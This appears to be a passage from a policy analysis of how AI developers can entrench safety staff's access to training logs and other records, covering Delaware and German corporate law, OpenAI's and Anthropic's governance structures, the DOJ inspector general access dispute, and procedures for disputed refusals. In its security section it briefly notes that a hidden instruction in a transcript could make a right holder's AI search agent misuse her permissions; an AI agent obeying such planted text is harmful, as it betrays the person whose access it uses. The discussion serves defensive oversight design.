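An investor who cannot get a right removed may ask its holders to waive it. Delaware courts have long refused to let a charter or bylaw abolish a stockholder's statutory right to inspect records, but the law on contractual waivers is less certain. Start-ups often ask employees and investors to waive inspection rights when they receive shares. The courts have required any waiver to be clear, but have not settled whether a clear waiver is always enforceable.

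A director has a better argument against a waiver than a stockholder does. Her inspection right exists so that she can do her job, and she can't do it well if she has agreed not to inspect records. But in *Kalisman*, the case about directors denied access to legal advice, the court accepted that the parties could agree in advance to limit what a director sees. An investor could try to extend that reasoning to other records and have its nominee sign away access to training logs before joining the board.

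A developer can prevent most of this by stating in its charter that no agreement may limit a director's access to safety records. If the investor asks for such a limit, the director can then say that she has no power to agree to it.

### How far a contract can bind a board

The main dispute on this point concerned the investment bank Moelis & Company. Before listing its shares in 2014, the bank signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, that required his written consent for 18 kinds of action, including adopting the annual budget and appointing senior officers. A pension fund for firefighters in West Palm Beach sued in 2023.

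In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held that these consent rights violated section 141(a) because the directors could not run the company without the founder's permission. The court noted that the bank could have lawfully achieved much the same result by putting the rights in its charter.

Many companies had similar agreements, and Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18). Since August 2024, a company has been able to promise a current or prospective stockholder that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with someone's consent. The board must set the minimum the company receives in return. A promise is unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter, or if Delaware law would forbid it even in a charter.

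In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis judgment because the fund had waited too long to sue. The court reasoned that a charter could lawfully have contained the founder's rights, so any defect made the agreement voidable rather than void from the start, and delay can bar a challenge to a voidable agreement. The court did not decide whether the agreement had been valid under the old law.

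A developer can now protect an access right quite firmly through a contract with a stockholder. OpenAI's nonprofit owns shares in the PBC, so the contract that gives its safety committee an approval right probably qualifies under section 122(18). An outside auditor usually owns no shares and can't rely on that section, but an audit contract doesn't need it, because letting someone read records takes no decision away from the board.

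A large investor could also use Section 122(18) against safety staff, by getting the company to promise never to show them the records of a joint project. If the charter grants safety staff access to those records, the promise is unenforceable to the extent that it conflicts with the charter. The section makes no such exception for bylaws or policies, which is a strong reason to put at least a short version of the right in the charter.

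### German law

German law gives companies much less freedom in writing their articles. Under section 23(5) of the Stock Corporation Act, the articles may depart from the statute only where it expressly allows this, and may add to it only where it does not already deal with a matter exhaustively. A German stock corporation therefore cannot remove its supervisory board's right to inspect the books, even if an investor demands it.

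But German law's strictness also rules out some protections that Delaware permits. Section 101(2) of the German Act lets particular shareholders appoint at most a third of the shareholders' representatives on the supervisory board. If Anthropic were a German company, it therefore could not give a trust the power to choose a majority. Protections at a Delaware company can be stronger or much weaker than the minimum German law guarantees, which nobody can waive.

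### What protects OpenAI's arrangements

OpenAI's nonprofit holds special Class N shares in the PBC. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), as long as the nonprofit keeps those shares, the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of action, including changing the PBC's mission, selling material assets, creating new shares that can vote on directors and amending the PBC's Corporate Governance Guidelines. The PBC also needs approval for any charter or bylaw change that would "disproportionately and adversely affect" the Class N holder's rights, even if the change happens through a merger.

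The reference to mergers matters because a company can sometimes escape a charter clause by merging into another company whose charter lacks it. Delaware courts have held that a veto over amendments does not automatically cover mergers. A developer that entrenches an access right should copy this wording and extend it to cover a move to another state and the transfer of model development to an affiliate.

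The nonprofit's veto may not protect an access right that belongs to staff. If the PBC put the model clause in its charter and later repealed it, the safety researchers would lose their access right, but the nonprofit's own rights as the Class N holder might be unaffected, in which case it could not block the repeal. The drafter can avoid this by attaching the access right to the Class N shares and letting the nonprofit name anyone to exercise it.

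A quicker solution is to put the right in the Corporate Governance Guidelines. At most companies the board can change such guidelines whenever it likes, but OpenAI's board already needs the nonprofit's approval to do so. Because the guidelines would not let a researcher sue, this works best as a first step.

The support agreement obliges the PBC to lend the nonprofit staff and resources, and it cannot end without the nonprofit's written consent. But the two organizations could agree to narrow it, and the memorandum does not require them to tell the Attorney General if they do.

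The nonprofit's board could in fact give away a good deal. How much warning the Attorney General gets depends on what it is.

| What the nonprofit's board could give up | What the memorandum requires it to tell the Attorney General |
|---|---|
| The Class N shares | 21 days' notice, if giving them up counts as a change of control |
| Rights attached to those shares in the PBC's charter | 21 days' notice before it consents, if the reduction is material |
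| Part of the safety committee's authority | Advance notice of material changes, with no set number of days |
| Terms in the safety committee's contract with the PBC | A copy of material amendments, "promptly" |
| Terms in the support agreement | Nothing specific |
| The current Corporate Governance Guidelines | Nothing specific |

The Class N shares matter most, because the six approvals end if the shares are given up. The memorandum leaves that decision to the nonprofit's board, which largely overlaps with the PBC's. But the nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its mission, and the Attorney General could argue that giving up control for nothing in return breaches those duties.

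The 21-day notice period gives the Attorney General time to investigate and to ask a court for an urgent order. The period does not start until the nonprofit files a notice that includes all material facts. The Attorney General may demand more information and hire experts at the nonprofit's reasonable expense. But the notice does not give the Attorney General a veto, and if the office does nothing, the nonprofit can consent on the 22nd day.

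Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the memorandum ends only if OpenAI and the attorney general both agree in writing. This is stronger than most corporate promises, because neither OpenAI nor its investors can cancel it. But the attorney general is elected, and a successor could agree to end it or lose interest in enforcing it.

The parties to the memorandum are the Attorney General and the nonprofit. The public benefit corporation (PBC) appears only among the nonprofit's subsidiaries, so California may have to enforce the PBC's promises through the nonprofit that controls it. Safety staff are not parties, so if an executive ignores clause 13, on employees and resources, a researcher can tell the Attorney General but probably cannot sue under the memorandum.

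Stockholders have less control over the PBC than they would over an ordinary company. The nonprofit alone appoints the directors, but according to Not For Private Gain, stockholders can remove them by a two-thirds vote. They cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Stockholders could therefore remove a director who kept asking for training logs, but the nonprofit could then appoint another who asked for the same logs.

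### What a stock market listing might change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), but later postponed its plans. Its president, Greg Brockman, has since said he thinks the company will be ready to go public in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, which cites Reuters.

The changes that usually accompany a share listing, such as a new charter, new share classes and new contracts with investors, would put the Class N rights and the memorandum at risk. The listing by itself would not cancel either. The nonprofit would have to approve some of these changes. Not For Private Gain calls for the nonprofit to publish any such approval, and for OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive.

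Selling new shares could also make it harder for the nonprofit to protect directors from dismissal. The nonprofit started with about 26% of the equity. If votes are proportional to equity and the nonprofit votes all its shares to keep a director, the other stockholders need about 90% of their votes to reach the two-thirds of all votes required for dismissal. If the nonprofit's stake fell to 10%, they would need about 74%.

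Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, stress that the Class N shares are separate from that stake, so the nonprofit could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. They lead organisations in a coalition critical of OpenAI. The coalition has asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI discloses the risks of this structure.

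They also point out that the PBC's charter does not define "safety and security". This matters for the access right because directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. A director who wants to repeal the right in exchange for funding could claim that it is just a staffing rule. She could also argue that the money serves the mission by keeping OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals. A definition that explicitly covers access to records would defeat the first argument but not the second.

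A listing could also help safety staff. US companies that offer shares to the public must file their charter, bylaws and material contracts. If OpenAI's lawyers judge the safety committee's contract to be material, outsiders would be able to read it. Stock exchange rules restrict listed companies from reducing the votes of their public stockholders, so a developer that wants a special share with strong powers should create it before listing.

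Anthropic is doing this. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed on 26 October, describes three special classes of shares. Through Class T, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders will receive one Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Employees other than the founders will get Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters. (Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they normally have no vote and are unrelated to OpenAI's.)

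Outside investors could not repeal an ordinary clause in Anthropic's charter, because they could not outvote the founders. But the founders include the chief executive and the president, and an access right is meant to let safety staff get access without their permission. The directors elected by the Trust could still block a repeal, because a Delaware board has to propose a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on it. Attaching the right to the Class T shares would also give the Trust its own vote on a repeal.

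How much that would add depends on how easily others can override the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. A few weeks before the filing, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that converting Class T shares into ordinary ones required the consent of both the Trust and large majorities of other stockholders. The Trust's governing agreement was not public then, and loops presumed that it let a large majority of stockholders dissolve the Trust. Anyone relying on the Trust to protect an access right needs to read that agreement first.

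### Employment and exit agreements

Even an entrenched right fails if engineers are afraid to answer safety staff's questions. Engineers at OpenAI had reason to be afraid before 2024, because under the company's exit agreements, former employees who criticised it could lose all their vested equity, which is pay they had already earned (letter to Altman published by Senator Warren's office, 2024).

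After the press revealed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI announced that it would stop using and enforcing them. It told senators that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees and had updated its documents by July.

That month, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the company's agreements more broadly. They alleged that the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that the company required employees to keep the agreements secret and to give up the rewards that Congress offers whistleblowers. OpenAI's withdrawal of the non-disparagement terms shows that the company could drop such terms quickly once the public knew about them, though it does not prove these allegations.

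The lawmakers also asked which document would prevail if the employee handbook conflicted with an employee's contract. Every developer should answer this before it grants an access right, because an engineer will probably follow his contract if it forbids him to speak, even when the handbook encourages him to.

A confidentiality clause is the easiest to fix, because most of the secrets belong to the company, which can permit its staff to share them with a right holder. A non-disparagement clause needs an exception for truthful answers, since an answer such as "my manager ignored the alert" is also a criticism. Both the permission and the exception must remain in force after the job ends.

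Severance agreements need closer supervision, because managers negotiate them one at a time with people who may need the money. The board safety committee should approve the standard form and see every change made to it. Otherwise an executive could offer an engineer who ran a strange training run six months' pay to keep quiet about it.

Arbitration clauses send disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper, and it keeps technical secrets out of public hearings, but it also hides patterns of retaliation from the public. California could not simply exempt SB 53 claims from arbitration, because federal arbitration law overrides most state rules that single out arbitration agreements. A developer can exempt those claims voluntarily, or at least require that the committee receive every claim and decision.

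### Rules that void such terms

Several laws already limit what an employment contract can do. They differ in whom they protect and which terms they strike out.

| Rule | What it protects | What it forbids or voids |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17(a) | Communication with SEC staff about possible breaches of securities law | Any action that impedes it, including a threat to enforce a confidentiality agreement |
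| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 18 U.S.C. 1514A(e) | Employees, mainly of listed companies, who report certain kinds of fraud | Any waiver of their rights, and agreements made before a dispute that force them into arbitration |
| 10 CFR 50.7(f) | Nuclear workers who raise safety concerns with the NRC or their employer | Any term of employment or settlement that would prohibit, restrict or discourage this |
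| California Civil Code, s. 3513 | Laws "established for a public reason" | Private agreements that contravene them |
| Federal AI whistleblower bill, as introduced | Staff and contractors who report AI security lapses or violations | Waivers by contract or policy, including forced arbitration |

Rule 21F-17 applies to private companies as well as listed ones, so it applied to OpenAI in 2024. It covers only communication with the SEC about securities law. It protects an engineer who tells the SEC that his company misled investors about safety, but not one who tells the head of safety about a failed test. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects internal reports, but only those about certain frauds and breaches of securities rules. Its main protections would cover staff at Anthropic and OpenAI once the companies had to file public reports.

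Section 3513 is broader but vaguer. It lets people waive a law made solely for their own benefit, but a private agreement cannot override a law that protects the public. SB 53's whistleblower protections are probably the second kind, and SB 53 itself forbids contracts that prevent protected disclosures. Section 3513 would not stop anyone from waiving an access right in a company document, because that document is not a law.

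The federal bill would make its protections non-waivable throughout the country, but a developer can't rely on it unless it becomes law.

The nuclear rule is the best model for a developer to borrow from. It protects warnings to the employer as well as to the regulator, and it covers settlements, where departing staff are most likely to accept money to stay silent. Its use of the word "discourage" means it would also cover an agreement that permits an engineer to speak but makes him repay his severance if he does.

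> **Other agreements (illustration)**
>
> No agreement with the company may prohibit, restrict or discourage a truthful answer to a right holder, or make pay, equity or severance depend on withholding such an answer. A right holder may not waive the access right, and any term limiting it has no effect. This paragraph prevails over any other company document that conflicts with it. The company must include this paragraph in every employment, contractor and severance agreement.

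The last sentence matters because an engineer who has signed the paragraph can rely on it in court, which a policy alone may not allow. The wording does not cover confidentiality agreements with customers and suppliers, which the company cannot change alone. New contracts with them should let the company show their material to safety staff who are bound to secrecy, and the company can ask for the same exception when old contracts come up for renewal.

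### An investor makes removal a condition

Suppose a developer has enough cash for four more months. An investor fears that safety staff will leak the design of the next model, so it offers $5 billion on the condition that the company first removes their access right. The chief executive wants the money and has never liked the right.

Investors have attached conditions this large to their funding. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the funding into debt unless the company converted to a more traditional for-profit business, according to The Fletcher School. It completed a restructuring about a year later. The condition gave OpenAI a financial reason to restructure, though other pressures also pushed it that way.

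If the safety staff's right of access is in a company policy, the chief executive issues a new policy and the deal closes. The safety staff may not find out until a request goes unanswered. If the right is in the bylaws and the charter lets the board amend them, the directors have to vote on the change. They will at least hear the arguments, but most will probably agree because the company has only four months' cash left.

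If the developer has a contract with an outside body, the investor must persuade that body as well as the developer. The developer could still break the contract and offer to pay damages, which would be hard to calculate because access to records has no clear monetary value. The contract should therefore entitle the outside body to a court order for access as well as damages. A controlling nonprofit may also want the deal for its own reasons. OpenAI's nonprofit receives more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold, and *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this could lead the nonprofit to favour speed over caution.

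To repeal an ordinary charter clause, the board must propose the repeal and the holders of a majority of the votes must approve it. This leaves a public record and takes time, though founders who hold most of the votes can finish it in a day. Requiring a two-thirds vote helps only if the people who want the repeal hold less than that. An investor who wants the repeal might also supply part of the money first, receive voting shares and then vote for it, so the company should count the votes attached to the shares it is about to issue as well as existing votes.

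If the right is attached to a special share, the deal cannot go ahead without the holder's consent, so the investor will look for something the holder wants. Anthropic's use of trustees with no financial stake in the company is valuable for this reason, but even they may consent if told that the company will otherwise run out of money and lose to a worse rival.

A settlement with a public authority slows the deal down further. If the settlement includes the right and can end only by mutual written consent, the investor needs a state official to agree to less oversight in exchange for private funding, which few officials would want to defend in public. OpenAI's memorandum is weaker because the nonprofit can give up several of its powers after notifying the Attorney General, and some without notice.

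If a statute guarantees the right, the developer cannot accept the condition. Its lawyers tell the investor that any such promise would be unenforceable, and the investor must either drop the condition or lobby for a change in the law. This also helps the chief executive, who no longer has to choose between the investment and the right.

The investor can still seek much the same result by demanding a smaller safety budget, a new head of safety or a promise that no employee will open the next model's files without the investor's consent. The outside holder's veto should therefore cover agreements that restrict the use of the right as well as amendments that repeal it. Before signing, the company should also have to send the holder any proposed funding term that mentions safety staff, records or confidentiality.

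The investor's fear of leaks may also be reasonable. The company can offer better vetting, an access log and a secure room for the most sensitive designs without removing safety staff's right of access. The company gives up very little if the investor accepts, and a refusal tells the directors that the investor probably cared about something besides leaks.

### Whether entrenchment locks in mistakes

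Making a rule hard to change also makes its mistakes hard to correct. Nobody has much experience with access rights at AI developers, so the first drafts will contain errors. For example, a deadline of one working day may be unworkable during an outage, or a duty to keep every agent transcript may create a store of secrets that attracts thieves. The field changes every few months, so a rule that takes a year to amend could do real harm.

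Making a right hard to remove can also protect the wrong people. Ken Moelis used an agreement to keep power over a bank he had taken public. *Not For Private Gain* notes that if most of the nonprofit's directors were loyal to the public benefit corporation, the nonprofit's power over appointments would mainly shield those directors from OpenAI's large stockholders. An outside party with a veto could likewise use it to extract money or favours unrelated to safety.

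These are good reasons to entrench very little. The charter needs to guarantee only that named holders may question employees and read safety records without an executive's permission, and that nobody may punish a truthful answer. Deadlines, lists of records and storage periods can go in a schedule that the board may change after consulting the holder. If the schedule makes the right useless, for example by allowing a year for each reply, the holder can challenge it as a breach of the charter.

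The core should also be amendable with outside consent. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing provides for the possible end of its special shares to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". An access right needs the same flexibility, provided that the people it is meant to check cannot amend it on their own.

In an emergency, such as an intruder taking over a right holder's account, the board could suspend part of the right for up to seven days. It should have to tell the outside holder the same day and get that holder's consent for any extension. Without this power, executives facing a real leak would be tempted to ignore the rule, and people would get used to seeing them do it.

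If the right is too broad, engineers lose time and more people see secrets, but executives will complain about both, whereas directors may never learn what they missed if the right is too narrow or has been removed. A leak of model weights would be a more serious result of an overly broad right, but the model clause does not allow right holders to copy them. For most other records, it makes sense to keep the existing text in force while the board and the outside holder dispute a change. The holder should have to answer each proposal within a fixed time, such as 30 days, and give reasons for any refusal.

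## Deciding refusals over privilege, trade secrets and security

Even if nobody can repeal the right of access, a company may still defeat it by refusing individual requests. For example, the general counsel might withhold a log on the grounds that it contains legal advice or a customer's secrets, and the researcher might disagree. The model clause sends such disputes to an independent reviewer, but doesn't specify who that is or what happens if the reviewer is late. A six-year dispute at the US Department of Justice shows how much these details matter.

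### How "all records" came to mean some records

The Department's inspector general examines its agencies, including the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), and by law had access to "all records" available to the Department. Horowitz (2015), the inspector general, testified in *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight* that the Department had never questioned this access before 2010. His office had even read the records it needed to review the cases of the spies Robert Hanssen and Aldrich Ames.

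In 2010 and 2011, FBI lawyers concluded that he should not see grand jury material, wiretapped communications or certain credit information. They also listed about ten other categories he might not be allowed to see, including communications with lawyers and anything under a non-disclosure agreement. He eventually got the records in every review he cited, but some took months, and he usually had to ask senior officials in person.

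The Department also began to require permission for the three main categories from the Attorney General or the deputy, who could give it only if the review would help them manage the Department. They had always given it when the issue arose, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *180 Day Report to Congress on the Impact of Section 218* (2015). Horowitz argued that having to ask still undercut his independence.

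The FBI had a legal reason for caution, because its staff could face penalties for disclosing such material unlawfully. In a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the FBI (2015) reported that it had produced 15,416 emails for two investigations into retaliation against whistleblowers. It left out only part of one sentence and the attachments to 109 emails, and offered to process these if the inspector general needed them. But its lawyers had to review everything to find those few items, so an objection to a tiny share of the records delayed all of them.

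In December 2014, Congress barred the Justice Department from spending money to deny the inspector general access, except under an "express limitation" in the section of law that granted that access. Within days of learning about the rule, the Drug Enforcement Administration agreed to hand over an email and other material it had been withholding since the autumn. The FBI held to its position and by April 2015 had raised new objections about informants' identities and bulk counterintelligence information.

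The Department had asked its own Office of Legal Counsel for a ruling in May 2014 and got one 14 months later. The Office's *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information* (2015) found that exceptions in the confidentiality laws covered most of the inspector general's requests. In the remaining cases, one law required disclosure and another forbade it. The Office reasoned that a specific law normally prevails over a general one, and that a law overrides protections for highly sensitive information only if Congress makes that clear, which the word "all" did not do. The 2014 funding rule was not clear enough either, because "express limitation" could refer to the limits in the confidentiality laws themselves.

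Congress tried again in December 2015 and forbade withholding records under any law that did not expressly name the inspector general and limit his access. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (2016) found this wording clear and concluded that the Department "may (and must)" disregard the three confidentiality laws until the fiscal year ended. U.S. Congress' *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016* (2016) then made a similar rule permanent.

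### What a drafter can learn from the dispute

A company's general counsel could use the same argument. If the access clause covers "any record" but an older policy sets out in detail who may read customers' transcripts, the general counsel can argue that the detailed policy prevails. The clause therefore needs to expressly override other company documents. It should also state that its list of grounds for refusal is complete, so that the company can't invent new ones during a dispute, as the FBI did.

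One ground for refusal in the model clause, that "the law forbids disclosure", is still broad. Horowitz cited preliminary research that found more than 1,000 laws limiting disclosure. The general counsel should have to name the provision and explain why none of its exceptions applies. At the Department of Justice, that requirement would have settled most of the dispute early.

Horowitz also feared that witnesses would become less forthcoming if the agency could later accuse them of improper disclosure. The clause should protect an engineer who answers in good faith, even if the reviewer later decides that the company could have withheld the information.

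The 2016 Act still allows some refusals. For example, the Secretary of Energy may withhold certain nuclear and intelligence information from the department's inspector general on national security grounds. The Secretary must give written reasons within seven days, and the inspector general must report the matter to Congress within 30 days of receiving them. A developer can handle its own exceptions in the same way, by naming the person who may refuse and making sure that someone above that person learns of each refusal.

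### When a refusal is reasonable

Most good reasons for refusing access to a record justify changing how the right holder sees it, and only a few justify withholding it entirely.

Legal privilege lets a company ask its lawyers frank questions without having to disclose the answers to its opponents in court. Showing legal advice to an outside auditor may end that protection. But privilege covers the advice, not the underlying facts, so emailing a training log to a lawyer does not make it privileged. Executives who copy lawyers into every discussion of a failed test, or have a law firm commission the only technical report on an incident, are probably using privilege as a pretext. The company can redact legal advice from a record and release the rest. A director on the safety committee can usually read the advice, since directors normally share the company's privilege.

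Trade secrets are a weaker ground for refusing access, and the model clause leaves them out. A secret keeps its legal protection when employees who owe the company confidentiality read it. As Brundage and colleagues point out, companies routinely show sensitive information to potential acquirers and to security firms that test their defences. It is useful to check who can already open the record. If 200 engineers can, secrecy is no reason to keep it from the head of safety. If only ten people know a new model design, she could read it on site but copy only the pages the reviewer has approved. A supplier's secrets are harder to handle because the company may have promised not to share them. The company should redact only the supplier's material and ask the supplier for consent the same day.

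Personal data belongs to people who have no part in the dispute. A customer may have told a chatbot about an illness, and the safety team rarely needs to know whose illness it was. The company can replace names with codes, using the same code each time a person appears so that a researcher can still notice that an agent contacted one person forty times. Withholding a whole transcript on privacy grounds looks like a pretext if engineers search the same transcripts to fix bugs.

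A developer that works for a defence or intelligence agency may hold classified records, which neither its executives nor its board can lawfully show to someone without clearance. The practical answer is to give the right of access to a deputy with the necessary clearance, who can read the records and tell the committee whether they support the company's account, without revealing their contents. The agency must also agree that the deputy's work requires access to them. Clearance can take many months, so the company should apply before it starts the project. Executives are using classification as a pretext when they cite it to withhold records that no agency has classified, such as the training logs of a general model that a defence customer later bought.

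Model weights need the strictest protection, and the model clause already forbids right holders from copying them. The company may also need to delay other access during an emergency. If an intruder is active in its network, security staff may reasonably refuse to open new connections for a day or two, as long as they preserve the records. A security refusal that lasts for weeks, or that covers old incident tickets, deserves suspicion.

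Executives can create the last ground for refusal by opening an investigation of the requester. If the company suspects a researcher of leaking designs, letting her keep searching its files would be reckless. But the investigation looks like a pretext if it began just after an awkward request, or if the company freezes the request as well as her account. A colleague should take over the request with its original deadline, as would happen if she had left the company. The committee should choose the investigator.

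The U.S. Congress set up a comparable system for complaints against inspectors general. Complaints go to a committee chaired by another inspector general. Officials first have seven days to sort a complaint, then the committee normally has 30 days to decide whether to investigate and 150 days to finish the investigation. A researcher's suspension should not last that long without review. A developer could give its investigator ten working days to show the committee enough evidence to continue the suspension.

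### A procedure for disputes

The following steps fit the deadlines in the model clause.

1. The general counsel objects in writing before the deadline for access. The objection identifies the exact record or passage, the ground, and the lesser measure the company would accept. The company delivers everything else on time.
2. The company tells the board safety committee about the objection the same day. Within one working day, it places the disputed record in a locked folder that the reviewer can open. The right holder may reply or accept the lesser measure.
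3. The reviewer reads the record and decides within five working days of the objection. The company has to prove its ground, and the reviewer chooses the mildest restriction that protects the interest at stake.
4. If the reviewer has not decided by then, the folder opens to the right holder for reading but not copying. Where reading would be a crime, as with classified records, the dispute goes to a substitute reviewer with clearance.
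5. The company may ask a court to intervene, but must comply in the meantime unless the court orders otherwise.
6. The committee receives each decision, and a quarterly count of objections by ground, department and length of delay.

The first step prevents the kind of delay that the FBI's review of every email caused.

Release by default is the most controversial step, because disclosure can't be undone. A company could lose a valuable secret because the reviewer fell ill. A named substitute makes that unlikely, and the ban on copying limits the damage. Without a default, the side that benefits from delay has no reason to hurry. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General complained that, through its permission process, the Department in effect assumed the FBI was right during the 14 months it waited for legal advice. The 2016 Act only partly solves this problem. When another agency's inspector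 general asks for grand jury material, the Attorney General must grant the request unless one of five listed harms is likely. But the Act does not specify what happens if the Attorney General misses the 15-day deadline.

The locked folder also makes the decision easier to enforce, because a reviewer who can unlock a file doesn't need an executive's cooperation. If the reviewer could only order the executive to hand over the file, the executive could ignore the order, and the right holder would have to go to court. Unlocking works for logs and tickets, but not for interviews, where the committee has to instruct the employee to answer.

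A general counsel could abuse the procedure by objecting to every request, and a right holder could do so by sending more requests than anyone can examine properly. Either pattern should show up in the quarterly count, and the committee can then replace the general counsel's delegate or tell the right holder to set priorities.

### Who should decide

The times below are rough estimates for planning, since the length of a dispute depends on how hard the company fights.

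| Decision-maker | Likely time | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee chair | A few hours to three days | Knows the company and can act at once | May be close to the chief executive, and may lack legal or technical knowledge |
| Outside counsel | Two to ten working days, if the committee has hired the firm beforehand | Understands privilege and secrecy laws | May hope for more work from the company |
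| Arbitrator | One to three weeks if named in advance; often a year in an ordinary case | Gives a binding decision that a court can enforce | Costs more and usually needs a technical adviser |
| Regulator | Weeks to months | Does not depend on the company for its fees | Would need a new legal power to settle disputes inside AI developers |
| Court | Days to weeks for an emergency order; about one to four months for a Delaware inspection suit, and longer after an appeal | Can punish disobedience | Too slow for most decisions about a release, and closed to most safety staff |

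An inspection suit in Delaware begins with a director's written demand. If the company refuses, she files a complaint, the two sides exchange evidence, and a judge holds a short trial, often based mainly on documents. A suit that takes three months could take up most of the time between two major releases.

A court can act faster if the person suing shows she will suffer harm that money cannot repair. A director might persuade a judge that releasing a model would cause such harm, but judges are reluctant to stop a business decision on a few days' evidence. An emergency order that only requires the company to preserve the logs is much easier to get, and worth asking for on the first day.

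The committee chair can rule quickly, but may have asked for the record and should not rule on his own request. The best choice for most companies is an arbitrator whom the committee appoints for a fixed term, paid a fee that doesn't depend on the outcome. A retired judge with experience of trade-secret cases would suit the job, and a security engineer from outside the company could advise on technical claims. The company's contract with its outside holder, such as a controlling nonprofit, should make the arbitrator's decisions binding so that the company can't treat a decision it dislikes as advice.

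The chair can still have a limited emergency power for when a release is due before the arbitrator can decide. The chair could then order the company to let one cleared right holder read the record that day, or ask the committee to postpone the release. The court remains available if the company disobeys.

### Whether wide access helps spies and leakers

Security staff have a serious objection to such broad access. An engineer usually sees only the files of his own project, while a right holder can ask for records from every project. A rival or foreign intelligence service that bribes, threatens or hacks her may therefore gain more than it would from most engineers. If she uses an AI agent to search transcripts, the agent has her permissions, and a malicious instruction hidden in a transcript might make it misuse them.

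Outside evaluators add to the risk of a leak even when they never see the weights. Goyal and colleagues note that people who can only query a model may still be able to extract training data or use its answers to train an imitation. If a less careful developer obtained a training method this way, the access right would have increased the danger it was meant to reduce. Unlike a leak, a mistaken refusal can be corrected soon afterwards.

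The inspector general's office provides some evidence that examiners can keep secrets. Horowitz said the office had never mishandled the disputed types of record since its creation in 1988, and witnesses from the Department and the FBI agreed, Federal News Network reported. But a developer's safety staff may not undergo the strict vetting that federal investigators do, and the office's record would not include undetected leaks. In the Hanssen and Ames cases, which the office reviewed, the leakers were an FBI agent and a CIA officer doing their agencies' ordinary work rather than examiners. Two cases are too few to show how common each kind of leak is. But where hundreds of engineers can already open training logs, giving access to a dozen vetted right holders adds modestly to the risk, provided that no single account can open everything.

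Tiered access would prevent that. Every right holder could read and copy incident tickets, alerts and minutes. Training logs and agent transcripts could stay in the company's systems, where right holders could search them and save extracts to a protected folder. Two named right holders could read unreleased designs and raw training methods in a secure room and copy only what the reviewer approves. Executives would be tempted to put embarrassing records in the most restricted tier, so the committee should define the tiers. Moving a record to a more restricted tier should never pause a pending request.

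The company can also log every file a right holder opens. A log can reveal that an account is downloading thousands of files at night, and it deters people who know they would be caught. But executives can also use it to see what the people examining them are reading. A vice-president who sees that the researcher has opened the May alerts can guess what she suspects, speak to the engineers before she does and work out who tipped her off.

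One solution is to let security staff detect theft without learning the subject of the request. They could see a code instead of a name, together with the amount of data and the time, but not the file titles. If the pattern looked dangerous, they could block the account immediately. To learn who was behind the code and what she had read, they would need the reviewer's consent and a written reason. The committee would hear about every block the same day, and a colleague would continue the request. An executive could still tell security staff to block an account he found inconvenient, but he could not do it repeatedly without the committee noticing.

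This makes the security team's job harder, because an investigator following a lead and a spy collecting material may download the same amount, and the file titles are often the best way to tell them apart. The block limits the harm while the reviewer checks the titles, but it occasionally interrupts honest work. The company should also let the reviewer's security adviser see the full log at any time, since the adviser does not answer to executives.

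Codes offer little protection in a small company, where only three people might plausibly have opened a particular file. For ordinary records, it is better to copy all tickets, alerts and logs automatically into a searchable archive that the safety function controls. The teams under examination then see only a routine nightly transfer, whatever the researcher searches for. The archive is an attractive target for thieves, so it should exclude weights and unreleased designs. Right holders who need those will have to accept that a few people outside the safety function know they have looked.

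## Testing whether access works in practice

A developer can adopt all these rules and still not follow them. Its executives may answer easy requests promptly and let the hard ones lapse, while the directors see only a long list of answered requests. The board safety committee needs a few measurements to find out whether the access right works, and it has to check some of them itself.

### Five measures and how to game them

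| Measure | What to count | How a developer can game it | How to catch this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Working days from the request to the last record delivered | Restart the clock whenever the right holder clarifies her request, or close it after a partial answer | Let the right holder decide when a request is complete |
| Requests refused or cut down | Refusals, partial answers, summaries and withdrawn requests, as a share of all requests | Persuade her to narrow or withdraw a request before anyone records a refusal | Log each request as she first wrote it |
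| Private interviews | The share of interviews with no manager present | Coach the engineer beforehand, or ask him afterwards what he said | Survey interviewed engineers anonymously |
| Incidents that reached the committee | The share of tickets in the engineers' tracker that the committee received | Label incidents as routine bugs, or bury the serious ones among hundreds of trivial ones | Sample the whole tracker, including the bugs |
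| Records destroyed before anyone could read them | Requested records that someone deleted too early | Move the discussion to disappearing messages, so that there is no record to delete | Compare requests with deletion logs, and ask engineers where they discussed the matter |

An average response time can hide a long delay on the request that mattered most. If a company answers 19 requests in one working day each and takes 40 days to answer the twentieth, the average is about three days. The committee should therefore ask how long the slowest response took and what that request was about.

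A refusal rate of zero is weak evidence that access works if safety staff have stopped making awkward requests. The rate is more informative if the committee also knows how many requests staff made and how many concerned a training run or release still under way.

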